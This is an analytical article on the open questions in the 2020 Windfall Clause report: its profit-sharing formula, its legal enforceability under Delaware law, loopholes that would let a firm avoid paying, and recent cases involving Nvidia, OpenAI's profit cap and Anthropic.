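# Open questions in the Windfall Clause report (2020)

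## The pledge, its payment formula and the questions left open

The Windfall Clause is a proposed pledge for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A company that signs it commits in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever grow so large that only an AI-driven economic transformation could explain them. Until then, it pays little or nothing. The aim is to spread the gains from advanced AI beyond the shareholders of the few firms that might capture them.

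The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) closes with a "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Bostrom thought a firm could honour this and still make money. It would pay out its profits in the ordinary way up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above that with everyone. Signing such a pledge would cost next to nothing, because any given firm is very unlikely to earn more than the ceiling.

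Six years later, a group at Oxford University's Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute, developed the suggestion into a draft policy. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) argued that such a pledge would be lawful under American corporate law, cheap to sign and worth exploring. The authors disclosed that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, helped to fund the work and employed the lead author, Cullen O'Keefe.

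The Windfall Clause report responds to the worry that AI might come to do most work more cheaply than people can. Many people would then lose their livelihoods through no fault of their own, while the income went to whoever owned the machines. The report treats a more than trivial chance of this as enough reason for a pledge that costs little unless the windfall arrives. It does not claim that this outcome is likely.

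A signatory is a firm that has agreed to the pledge. The distributor is the body that receives the money and spends it or passes it on, and it is also the other party to the contract. Profits are income before income tax. Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Windfall profits are a single firm's annual profits of at least about 1% of GWP.

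That last definition differs from the one in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a short paper that shares the report's title. The paper defined a windfall by its cause, as profits a firm could not earn without a fundamental breakthrough in what AI can do. The two definitions could cover different firms. For example, a company could reach 1% of GWP by selling equipment to the people who make the breakthroughs.

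### Where the open questions are

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that they had left much work on the pledge undone, and wrote that they were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted". The report has no single list of open questions. Some appear under "Directions for Further Investigation", which follows the payment formula and deals only with that. Others come up in a long chapter of objections, where the usual reply is a partial answer and a call for more work. The rest are in two appendices, one on whether courts would enforce the pledge and one sketching three bodies that might distribute the money.

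A talk that O'Keefe gave in 2019, while the research was under way, does end with a list:

- How should one measure a windfall: by profits or by market value, and relative to the world economy or in absolute terms?
- How can the pledge avoid handicapping well-meaning firms against rivals that refuse to sign?
- How would it fit with other policies aimed at the same problems?
- Who should distribute the money, and how?

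O'Keefe described the first two as questions the group had already wrestled with and the last two as still largely open, and he called the second question more important than the first. If only the most public-spirited developers signed, and signing left them with less to reinvest or made it harder to raise capital, the pledge would make a less scrupulous firm more likely to reach advanced AI first. The 2020 report conceded that the project might not be worth pursuing if perverse incentives turned out to be unavoidable.

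### The payment formula

The Windfall Function is the report's rule for calculating how much a signatory owes from its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues began with six properties it should have. Outsiders should find it easy to check whether a firm has met its obligations (transparency). The sum should depend on the size of the world economy (scale-sensitivity) and be large enough to make a real difference to the problems that motivated the pledge (adequacy). Signatories should pay small amounts before they reach windfall profits (pre-windfall commitment). These payments would give distributors some practice, and a firm that had made them would struggle to persuade a court that it never meant to bind itself. Earning more should always leave the firm better off (incentive alignment). The pledge should not severely disadvantage signatories against firms that have not signed (competitiveness).

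The Windfall Clause report then sketches one formula as a proof of concept. Like an income tax, the formula sets a rate for each band of profits, but it defines the bands as shares of gross world product (GWP). In the worked example, a signatory earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, close to the median date by which surveyed AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every economically relevant task. The example uses the OECD's GWP forecast for that year, $268 trillion. Both sums are in 2010 dollars.

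| Band (profits as a share of GWP) | Rate on profits within the band | Profits in the band, 2060 example | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | none | $0 |

The total is $488.12 billion, just under a tenth of the firm's profits, and more than Americans gave to charity in 2018.

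Each rate applies only to the profits inside its own band, which prevents a sudden jump in what a firm owes. When the firm in the example crosses 1% of GWP, at $2.68 trillion, it owes $200 million on its next billion dollars of profit instead of $10 million, and it owes no more on the profits below that threshold. If each rate applied to all of a firm's profits, the amount owed at the same threshold would rise from about $27 billion to $536 billion. The firm would then have to earn over $600 billion more to be as well off as it was just below the threshold, so it would have a strong incentive to stop there. Bostrom's version has a related weakness. It sets a ceiling and gives away all profits above it, which is a 100% rate, so the firm in the example would hand over $4 trillion and gain nothing from any profit past the first trillion.

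The total owed rises smoothly with profits, but firms still have a reason to spread profits across years, because the formula applies to each year separately and its rates rise steeply. A firm that earns 1.8% of gross world product in one year and nothing in the next owes about ten times as much as one that earns 0.9% in each.

The 1% rate is based on the share of pre-tax earnings that large American companies already give away, which is about 1%, and the 20% rate sits just under the US federal corporate tax rate of 21%. For the top rate, The Windfall Clause argues that a firm with profits of 10% of GWP, at a generous profit margin of 20%, would take in at least half of all the revenue in the world. This overstates the firm's share, because GWP counts only the value each business adds, and the world's total sales are much larger. Margins can also be far above 20%. Nvidia, the chip designer,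 kept about 65% of its revenue as pre-tax profit in its last full financial year. At that margin, a firm would reach the top band with sales worth about 15% of GWP.

O'Keefe and colleagues listed six ways to change the formula. The simplest is to move the bands and rates, or to let the rate climb continuously, though a continuous rate would be harder for outsiders to follow. The pledge could also replace proportional profits with a different measure, call for shares instead of cash, cap what each shareholder can receive (as OpenAI did at the time), or take account of the tax a signatory pays.

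The remaining option, and the strangest, would ask less of firms that are more likely to earn a windfall, because the same promise has a higher expected cost for them. This is fair between signatories and might persuade the front-runners to sign, but it would raise the least money when there was the most to share.

### Profits or market value, relative or absolute

Profits are easy to look up, but a signatory can fairly easily reduce them, and so owe less, by spending more. The Windfall Clause report gives needless capital spending as an example. Because the AI industry spends so heavily, this kind of evasion is hard to distinguish from sensible reinvestment. The report leaves the accounting rules for later.

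The Windfall Clause report singles out market value, the combined price of all a company's shares, as an especially promising alternative. Managers cannot easily talk down their own share price without angering shareholders. O'Keefe said in the 2019 talk that market value is also a better guide to what a firm will earn over the long run. The drawback, noted in a footnote to the report, is that a firm might have to pay in a year when it made no profit. This is a real possibility for a young AI company whose share price is high because of what investors expect it to earn later.

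Using market value raises two further difficulties. An annual charge would count the same expected profits again each year for as long as the share price reflected them. A signatory's share price also already reflects what investors expect the company to give away, so the pledge would lower the market value used to calculate what it owes. Market value looks more workable as a trigger for handing over shares, which takes no cash, than as a basis for annual payments.

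Whatever the measure, the pledge must specify whether the threshold moves with the world economy. A fixed sum becomes a smaller share of the economy as the economy grows. Bostrom's trillion dollars was about 1.2% of GWP in 2018, close to the report's own threshold for a windfall, but it would be less than 0.4% of the OECD's forecast for 2060, even before inflation. A relative threshold avoids this problem but creates another if AI makes the whole economy grow fast, as the pledge presupposes, because the profits needed to reach the threshold would also rise fast.

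O'Keefe and colleagues noted that GWP in 2060 could be higher than forecast if advanced AI arrives, but set this aside to keep the example simple. If AI doubled GWP to $536 trillion, the firm's unchanged $5 trillion would be 0.93% of the total. It would not reach the 20% band, and the amount it owes would fall from $488 billion to less than $45 billion.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the money is for. If the concern is one company's size relative to the rest of the economy, the formula works as it should, because the company is a smaller share of a larger economy. If the purpose is to support people whose work has lost its value, the formula falls short, because doubling output does not reduce their number and nothing ensures that the extra output reaches them. A real pledge could tie the threshold to GWP at the date of signing plus an ordinary rate of growth. Signatories would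 then owe more than under the report's formula if AI made the world much richer. The report does not consider this variant.

### Who passes the thresholds now

For comparison, the report uses 2018, when GWP was $85.8 trillion. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned about $111 billion, or 0.129% of GWP, and was the only firm above the 0.1% line. Apple came second with $59.5 billion, about 0.07% (the report has 0.06%). Elsewhere the report says that no existing firm would have owed anything, but under its own bands Aramco would have owed roughly $250 million. Both profit figures appear to be after tax, although the report defines profits as income before tax. The difference matters most for a company like Aramco, whose taxes go to the government that owns it.

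Aramco is no longer the only company with profits in the second band. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, reports income before tax of $141.45 billion for the year to 25 January 2026, up from $84 billion the year before. The earlier figure was less than 0.1% of even 2018's GWP. The later figure is more than 0.1% of GWP unless GWP has grown by 65% in dollar terms since 2018, to $141 trillion.

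If GWP is taken as a round $120 trillion, Nvidia's profit is 0.12% of it, and the company would owe 1% of the $21.45 billion above the $120 billion threshold, or about $215 million. Under the same formula, any company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of pre-tax profit and $100 million on each further $10 billion, until the 20% rate starts at $1.2 trillion.

The amount Nvidia would owe also depends on how "profits" is defined. Its pre-tax income for the year included $8.9 billion of gains on stakes in other companies. Counting only operating income, the profit from its business operations, would cut the bill roughly in half, to about $104 million.

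Nvidia's more recent profits are much higher. Its net income after tax reached $65.3 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia expected to pay between 17% and 19% in tax this financial year, which implies about $80 billion before tax for the quarter. Four such quarters would total $320 billion, or 0.27% of GWP, and lead to a payment of about $2 billion. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in that quarter alone.

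Even Nvidia, the fastest-growing of the giants, is only about a quarter of the way to a windfall as the report defines it, but two more doublings would take it past $1.2 trillion. O'Keefe and colleagues thought it unlikely that any firm would go quickly from the first band to the third, and they counted on the years in between as time to practise with small sums. At its present pace, Nvidia would do so in about four years. That pace isn't guaranteed, because it depends on customers continuing to roughly double their spending.

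### Will the profits concentrate?

The formula raises large sums only if one firm earns a great deal by itself. If ten signatories each made 0.9% of gross world product (GWP), or 9% in total, they would together owe about $96 billion at a GWP of $120 trillion. A single signatory making the same 9% would owe about $1.9 trillion, twenty times as much. The pledge therefore depends on a forecast about the structure of the AI industry as well as one about the power of the technology.

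O'Keefe and colleagues gave several reasons to expect concentration. Automation can move income from workers to the owners of capital, either because machines become more productive relative to people or because the owners have enough market power to charge more than competition would allow. Ownership of capital is already concentrated, so this shift would increase inequality. They also thought AI looked like a natural oligopoly. An extra customer costs a digital firm little to serve, and a service may become more valuable as more people use it, so the largest supplier's advantage keeps growing. Finally, they expected AI systems to become general and apply lessons from one field to another. A company with many kinds of data and work in many fields would then have an advantage over specialists.

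The Windfall Clause report hedged its whole argument. Skills might not transfer between fields, in which case each industry could have its own monopolist. Algorithms might learn from less data, simulation might replace some of it, and privacy law might limit the rest. The report also noted that economists were far from agreement.

They have turned out to be right about generality. The same language model can now write software, answer medical questions and prove theorems. But no single company has the market to itself, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have all built such models and compete for the same customers. Open models, which anyone can run, add to the pressure on prices. Nvidia says that companies that run models for customers have cut their costs by up to ten times by using open models on its Blackwell chips. Nvidia has an interest in choosing a flattering figure because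 it sells the chips, but it is plausible that costs have fallen, since customers pay for little more than the computing when a free model is good enough.

Nvidia has built up large profits by supplying the computing. Fortune (2026) observed that part of what technology companies spend on building AI goes straight to Nvidia for its high-priced chips. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the October quarter, and Xinhua put its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, at 74.8%. With its January results, Nvidia announced a deal under which Anthropic expands its Claude model on Microsoft's cloud, which runs on Nvidia's systems. Anthropic and Microsoft both have competitors, but they both depend on Nvidia.

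Nvidia's profits support the report's general expectation that AI profits would be concentrated, but undercut its picture of who would benefit. They are weaker evidence than their size suggests, partly because such high margins attract competitors, and Google and Amazon already design their own AI chips. More importantly, Nvidia's profits are its customers' costs, so they show how much other companies are willing to invest in AI rather than how much AI has earned. If those investments succeed, a larger share of the profit could move to firms that sell or use AI models, and if they fail, Nvidia's profit shrinks too.

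The evidence on workers' share of income is even more limited. Nvidia's pre-tax profit is about two-thirds of its revenue, but Nvidia is a single chip designer that buys much of what it sells from other companies, so its profit margin is a poor guide to what happens to wages across an economy.

Deciding who should sign is an awkward part of designing the pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote mostly about AI labs, and defined a firm as one that builds or uses, or tries to build or use, AI systems capable of generating windfall profits. Nvidia arguably fits that definition because it publishes open models under the name Nemotron, though nearly all its money comes from hardware. The 2019 definition requires a breakthrough in AI capabilities, and Nvidia might argue that its customers made the breakthroughs. If only AI labs signed the pledge, Nvidia would owe nothing, even though its profits have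 already passed the first threshold.

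## Whether the pledge would be lawful, binding and hard to evade

A promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars invites lawsuits from shareholders who want the money. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that directors could lawfully make the promise and that it would bind the company. They relied mainly on the law of Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state.

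### Why directors could sign

Company directors owe a fiduciary duty to act in the best interests of the company and its shareholders, and giving away profits looks like a breach of it. The case that it is not rests on four premises:

- Delaware courts defer to directors' decisions about gifts.
- A gift must still be reasonable in size.
- Courts judge what is reasonable as of the day the directors sign.
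- On that day, the expected cost of the pledge is low.

Under the business judgment rule, courts leave a decision alone if the directors made it in good faith, informed themselves properly, had no personal stake in it and could rationally believe that it served the company. Earning goodwill counts as serving the company. In the 2019 talk, O'Keefe said that courts had upheld corporate giving in all seven cases in which shareholders challenged it. The 2020 report lists six cases, and three of them are weak evidence, because two were friendly suits, in which the parties were not really opponents, and the third was about a baseball club's refusal to play night games. Still, none of the six courts struck down a gift.

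Delaware courts treat the federal tax code as a "helpful guide" to how large a company's gifts can be. The code lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. The only Delaware case to test that figure is *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), in which shareholders of Occidental Petroleum objected to its paying for a museum to house the chief executive's art collection. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%. The court found the gift reasonable without choosing between them, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. A gift somewhat above 10% might therefore be found reasonable. But the court was only deciding whether to approve a settlement, and a gift would be harder to defend at a full trial.

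The third premise has better support. In a 2007 case about Tyson Foods, the Delaware court considered a promise of benefits to a consultant's wife after the consultant's death. It held that the relevant cost was the risk the company took on when it made the contract, not what it eventually paid. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the pledge to stock options. In 2005, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at six cents each, in a year when investors had valued the company at about $100 million. He used them in 2012 and 2013 and gained more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would be absurd pay for running a $100 million company, but options aren't usually judged by how much they end up paying.

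The comparison with stock options shows that a company may promise others part of a fortune it is unlikely to make. It is less useful for judging whether the promise is reasonable as a gift, because options pay people for work and give them a reason to raise the share price, whereas a charity neither works for the company nor tries to raise its share price. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that a court might depart from precedent because the contract is so novel.

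A public benefit corporation can sign the pledge more easily than an ordinary corporation. It is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company take this form. Its directors need not show that the pledge will pay for itself in goodwill. Delaware's statute protects any informed and disinterested balancing decision that a person of sound judgment could approve, and only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue over it. But the form doesn't make the pledge harder to abandon, because later directors could strike a different balance and members of the public have no right to sue them for it.

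Chinese law appears even more favorable to the pledge, at least as written. China's company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities", though no court enforces this. O'Keefe and colleagues described their reading of Chinese law as preliminary.

### What the promise costs on the day of signing

The fourth premise depends on an estimate of the pledge's expected cost. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe $488 billion a year under their formula. They discounted at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms, and got an expected cost of $649 million in 2010 dollars. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug maker Gilead Sciences, gave that year ($414 million in the same dollars).

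The calculation mistakenly multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay. Discounting at 10% usually means dividing by 1.1, which shrinks distant sums less. Over 41 years, this correction raises the expected cost to $1.08 billion, or 2.6 times Gilead's giving. Adjusting for inflation would raise it further. A cost of capital normally includes expected inflation, but these sums are in constant dollars, so taking out inflation of about 2% a year leaves a rate of roughly 8%.

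| Chance of a windfall | First payment | Discounting | Expected cost at signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41 years away | Multiply by 0.9 a year (the report's method) | $649 million |
| 1% | 41 years away | Divide by 1.1 a year | $1.08 billion |
| 1% | 41 years away | Divide by 1.08 a year | $2.8 billion |
| 1% | 10 years away | Divide by 1.1 a year | $20.7 billion |
| 10% | 10 years away | Divide by 1.1 a year | $207 billion |

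A large technology company could defend a gift of one or two billion dollars, so the corrections don't matter much for a firm like the one in the report. The changes in the last two rows matter far more, because bringing the first payment forward to ten years away multiplies the cost by about 19, and raising the chance to 10% multiplies it by another ten. No court has approved a gift anywhere near $207 billion. A company that tells investors it expects to build transformative AI soon would also struggle to tell a judge that the chance is 1%.

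Directors in that position would instead need an argument based on proportion. In the example, the firm gives away 9.8% of its profits if the windfall comes and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected cost is always 9.8% of the expected windfall. A firm with the $207 billion liability would have expected profits worth about $2.1 trillion. This argument doesn't weaken as the windfall approaches, but it does for larger windfalls, because the formula takes about 18% of profits when they equal 10% of gross world product (GWP) and more beyond that. A court would also have to measure a gift against profits that may never arrive. The tax code's guide refers to this year's taxable income, which an AI company that is losing money doesn't have.

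### Tax deductions

The 10% cap also limits how much of each payment a signatory could deduct from its taxable income. If taxable income equals profits, payments under the illustrative formula exceed the cap once profits are above about 1.91% of GWP. A company can carry the excess forward for five years, but this doesn't help if its payments exceed the cap every year.

Since 2026, under a tax act that Congress passed in July 2025, companies have also been able to deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 1% of taxable income. A signatory in the formula's 1% band always owes less than 1% of its total profits, because its first profits are exempt, so it could not deduct any of its payments unless it also gave elsewhere. Nvidia's hypothetical bill of $215 million, for example, is about 0.15% of its pre-tax profit. The firm in the 2060 example could deduct $438 billion of its $488 billion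 payment, which would save it $92 billion in tax at today's 21% rate.

The deduction also requires the recipient to be an organisation created in the United States. A trust or an unincorporated fund must use the company's gift within the country, but a charity set up as a corporation may spend it abroad. A worldwide trust for all living people, one of the options the report sketches, would therefore be a poor choice for a signatory that wanted the deduction.

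### Whether a court would enforce the promise

American courts do not ordinarily enforce a promise to make a gift, because a contract needs consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in return. The distributor could provide consideration by promising to set up charitable programmes and publicise the signatory's generosity. These promises need not be worth as much as the donation. Tax law gives the signatory a reason to keep their value low, because a donor can deduct only the part of a payment that exceeds the value of what it gets back.

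If a court found no consideration, the distributor could rely on promissory estoppel, which makes a promise enforceable if someone foreseeably relied on it and breaking it would be unjust. Section 90 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, treats a promised donation to charity as binding even without proof that anyone relied on it. California and New York still require some action in response to the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues thought that setting up a distributor, or persuading other firms to sign, would be enough.

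It is less certain how much the distributor would recover. Section 90 allows a court to limit the remedy "as justice requires", which, according to the commentary, can mean covering only what the charity spent in reliance on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues replied that courts often enforce the whole promise, citing, among other examples, a 1902 California case in which a company that had spent about $1,500 collected the full $2,000. That difference of about $500 is small compared with the distributor's claim, which would be for $488 billion a year even if it had spent only $1 billion on preparations. Consideration is a much safer legal basis, and a carefully drafted pledge would not depend on section 90.

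A shareholder might still ask a court to block the payments when they fell due. To get an injunction, the shareholder would have to win on the merits and show both irreparable harm and that blocking the payments was fair to everyone affected. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that a threatened breach of fiduciary duty probably counts as irreparable harm in Delaware. They relied instead on the fairness requirement, because courts very rarely take away an innocent outsider's rights under a contract. In a 2012 case about the sale of the pipeline company El Paso, the judge thought the shareholders would probably win and suffer irreparable harm, but still refused an injunction that would have forced new terms on the buyer.

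But the outsider has to be innocent. In the *Revlon* takeover case of the 1980s, the court blocked a friendly bidder's contractual rights, partly because the bidder had helped the board shut out a rival. A distributor created and staffed by the signatory's executives might look more like that bidder than like El Paso's buyer.

Shareholders would also have limited time to sue. Delaware courts generally allow three years from the wrongful act to sue over a breach of fiduciary duty. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, a shareholder sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract signed in 1986 and argued that each payment was a new wrong. The court held that any wrong happened when the company took on the obligation. A shareholder would therefore have to challenge the pledge within three years of signing, when it would probably still be costing the company nothing, which gives companies another reason to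 sign early.

### If both parties want to cancel

These protections deal with a shareholder who attacks the pledge while the signatory and the distributor defend it, but do little if those two agree to change it. The parties to a contract can generally amend or cancel it, and a distributor might accept $10 billion now to give up a claim that could be worth far more later. It might do so because it was short of money, because the signatory had influence over it, or because it thought the windfall would never come.

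The intended beneficiaries probably couldn't object. Courts usually don't let members of the public enforce a contract unless it clearly gives them that right. State attorneys general could object, because they supervise charities and can sue when a charity's managers give away its assets. But O'Keefe and colleagues cited research by the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne suggesting that attorneys general have little incentive to sue. Manne proposes that a charity's charter give an independent third party the right to monitor and sue its managers.

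O'Keefe and colleagues proposed involving a third party to keep a distributor's spending honest, but a third party would be at least as useful for stopping the distributor from releasing the signatory. The pledge could require the third party's consent to any amendment. Alternatively, several firms could make their promises to one another as well as to the distributor, so that each could sue if another withdrew. That might attract antitrust scrutiny, and the firms could still release each other if they all wanted to.

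### Ways to avoid paying

A signatory that couldn't cancel the pledge might try to evade it, most simply by booking profits in a related company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earned them. Standard accounts already include the profits of majority-owned subsidiaries. Counting subsidiaries' profits would still leave out companies in which the signatory holds only a minority stake and companies that its shareholders own directly.

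A signatory could also pay its profits to shareholders before the distributor collected. Delaware companies may generally pay dividends only out of surplus, which is their assets minus their liabilities and stated capital. A binding debt to the distributor would count as a liability and so reduce the surplus, but a company without a surplus can still pay "nimble dividends" from recent profits. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that the pledge require the signatory to pay the distributor first.

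This reply works once the money is due. Before then, the improbability that makes the pledge lawful may also keep the liability out of the company's accounts. Accounting rules generally require a company to record a possible future payment only if it is probable, and let it leave out a remote one altogether. A 1% chance of owing money from 2060 would therefore not reduce the surplus. Until a windfall arrived, the pledge would do little to stop the company from giving shareholders the AI business itself, which it could do by spinning it off as a separate firm that had not signed.

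Fraudulent transfer law fills part of the gap by allowing creditors, including some whose claims arise later, to undo a transfer that a debtor made to escape them. The distributor would have to prove that intention, or show that the company transferred assets for too little and kept too few to pay its debts. Either would be hard to prove if the spin-off came decades before the windfall and had an ordinary business reason. A better safeguard would be a term in the pledge forbidding the signatory to transfer important AI assets unless the recipient also signs the pledge.

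The same problem undermines the report's answer on asset sales. It describes a firm whose AI is certain to produce a windfall. If the firm sold the AI to a company that hadn't signed, the price would count as profit and the pledge would apply to it. Shareholders would therefore gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the firm.

A firm could evade the pledge by selling early to a buyer that hasn't signed it. In the report's example, a 1% chance of $5 trillion a year from 2060 is worth about $11.05 billion in 2019, before tax. The pledge takes $1.08 billion of that, leaving shareholders $9.97 billion. If the buyer offered $10.5 billion, both sides would be better off. The distributor would receive nothing, because the sale price would be far below the first threshold, which was about $86 billion in 2018. The loophole narrows as the windfall approaches, because the sale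 price would start to pass the thresholds.

A signatory could also exploit the definition of profit. Besides inflating its investment, it could pay its executives and staff much more, since pay is a cost and so reduces profit. In the talk, O'Keefe raised the possibility that AI companies would come to be run for the benefit of insiders, with little accountability to shareholders. The duty to perform a contract in good faith would rule out the most blatant schemes, but the pledge would need detailed accounting rules to prevent the others.

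Enforcing the pledge depends on the signatory obeying the courts. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might outmatch its opponents in court or bribe and threaten officials. Their suggested defences include choosing a country with strong courts, making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees, giving the distributor an ownership stake, and giving it access to any AI that would help the signatory in litigation. In the 2019 paper, they wrote that the pledge alone probably could not solve the problem of a firm intentionally flouting its commitments.

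### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

The closest real test so far is OpenAI. When it created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and everything above investors' caps was to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Unlike the pledge, the cap was built into the company's own structure, and the nonprofit's board managed the for-profit arm.

The cap lasted six years. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares. It also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so the warrant would pay out only if the company's value reached roughly $5 trillion, or more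 if it issued new shares.

The foundation may well do better under the new terms in most futures. It owns a quarter of the company whatever the profits, whereas under the report's formula a firm would not owe a quarter of its profits until they reached about 12.8% of GWP. But the foundation's share can shrink as the company issues stock, and it gets cash only when the company pays dividends or the foundation sells shares. It also gave up the part of the old arrangement that most resembled a Windfall Clause, so if OpenAI earns an extraordinary fortune, most of it will now go to the other shareholders.

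No court ordered this or had to approve it. The nonprofit was the beneficiary of the cap and agreed to replace it, much as a distributor might agree to amend the pledge. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in the states where OpenAI is incorporated and based, did constrain the restructuring. After talks with both offices, OpenAI dropped an earlier plan to end the nonprofit's control. The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on conditions, including that the nonprofit keep the power to appoint the new company's directors. Public officials therefore intervened, which is more than Manne's argument would predict, but they preserved the nonprofit's control rather than the cap.

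Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued to undo the change. He argued that OpenAI and its leaders had betrayed a charitable trust, and Ruwitch (2026) reported that a win could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion into the foundation. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk promised to appeal, but DW reported that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

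Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* quoted Musk's lawyer as saying there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". The case therefore leaves open whether a court would hold an AI company to a promise to benefit humanity. But it suggests a problem with time limits, which O'Keefe and colleagues treated as a protection for the pledge. Different rules applied in Musk's case, but a deadline can also defeat someone trying to enforce a charitable promise. A company that weakened its pledge gradually, years before any windfall, might be safe from challenge by the time the money arrived.

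## Why firms would sign, and what AI companies have pledged

Signing the pledge is voluntary, so companies need a reason to do it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that signing would win public goodwill, help a firm recruit and keep staff, and make governments less likely to regulate it harshly or seize it.

### What a firm might gain

The evidence on goodwill is weak. Some studies have found that companies spending more on social responsibility also do better financially, but profitable companies have more to spend on it. O'Keefe and colleagues described a virtuous cycle in which good works improve a firm's reputation and the resulting profits pay for more good works. Such a cycle would make it hard to tell how much of a firm's success comes from its good works. Customers may also care less about a payment that might fall due in 2060 than about what a company does now.

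The argument about staff is better. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and some at Google and Microsoft had protested against how their employers used the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues cited a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. A much smaller wage saving could cover the cost of the pledge. Saving 1% of a $10 billion annual wage bill would free $100 million a year, worth $1 billion at a 10% discount rate, which is close to the expected cost of signing for the firm in the 2060 example.

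The 38% figure compares different firms, which may differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that a firm could cut pay by improving its reputation. AI companies also pay people partly in shares, and the pledge would make those shares less valuable. Anthropic's employees seem willing to give some of theirs away. About half take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). For longer-serving staff, the company gives three shares for every one they pledge.

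O'Keefe and colleagues thought signing would reduce a firm's political risk because people who expect a share of its profits will want it to succeed. They thought this would help most abroad. A foreign government would have less reason to seize a firm that had promised to compensate the country's people, and other countries expecting a share would object to a seizure. But a government that could tax or seize most of a windfall may not settle for its population's share of a tenth of it.

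All three benefits depend on people believing the promise and valuing it. O'Keefe and colleagues called the pledge a "convincing, costly signal" of good intentions, but they also argued that directors may sign it because it costs so little. The pledge is costly only for a firm with a real chance of a windfall, so other firms shouldn't expect much credit for signing.

### Whether it is too late to sign cheaply

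In their 2019 paper, O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the pledge in force before any firm had a serious prospect of a windfall. Once a firm has that prospect, the expected cost of signing can quickly reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A company with windfall profits of $1.2 trillion a year before tax would be worth about $19 trillion if investors valued it at 20 times its after-tax profits. Investors who want a 10% annual return would pay about $7.3 trillion today for the certainty of owning that company in ten years, so Anthropic's valuation is consistent with a chance of up to about 20% that it will earn such profits by then. The true figure could be far lower, because investors also pay for profits well short of a windfall. But even a chance of a few per cent within ten years is a much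 better prospect than the one in the report's example.

So the leading firms have probably missed the time when signing cost next to nothing, though they could still sign. In the 2060 example, the pledge takes about a tenth of the firm's profits. Even if Anthropic's whole value came from the chance of a windfall that size, signing would reduce that value by about $150 billion. Shareholders would notice the loss, and might be less willing to overlook it than the shareholders of a small firm with distant prospects.

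### Whether investors would avoid signatories

The Windfall Clause could handicap well-meaning firms against less scrupulous rivals, because investors choosing between two similar AI companies will prefer the one that hasn't promised to give away its largest profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that this was a valid concern and suggested that a signatory could pay in shares or share options instead of cash, or with contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares when a specified event occurs. The firm could then sell new investors preferred shares with a claim on the windfall ahead of the charity's.

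A former equity analyst who writes under the name Larks replied that paying in shares instead of cash would barely help. A company can sell $1 billion of new shares to raise cash it owes, or buy back $1 billion of shares to offset those it hands over. Investors care about how much of the future profit they will receive, and the pledge reduces that by the same amount either way. Putting new investors ahead of the charity doesn't help much either, because priority only matters when a company can't pay everyone, and such a company wouldn't be earning a windfall.

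The firm could instead exempt the shares it issues after signing. This would protect new investors, but Larks showed how it would shrink the pledge. If a firm with 80 shares signed and then issued ten more, the top rate of 50% would fall to 44.4% of total profits. A start-up usually issues many more shares than that as it raises money and pays its staff. By the time it went public, the pledge might cover only 1% of its shares, and the firm could then buy those back.

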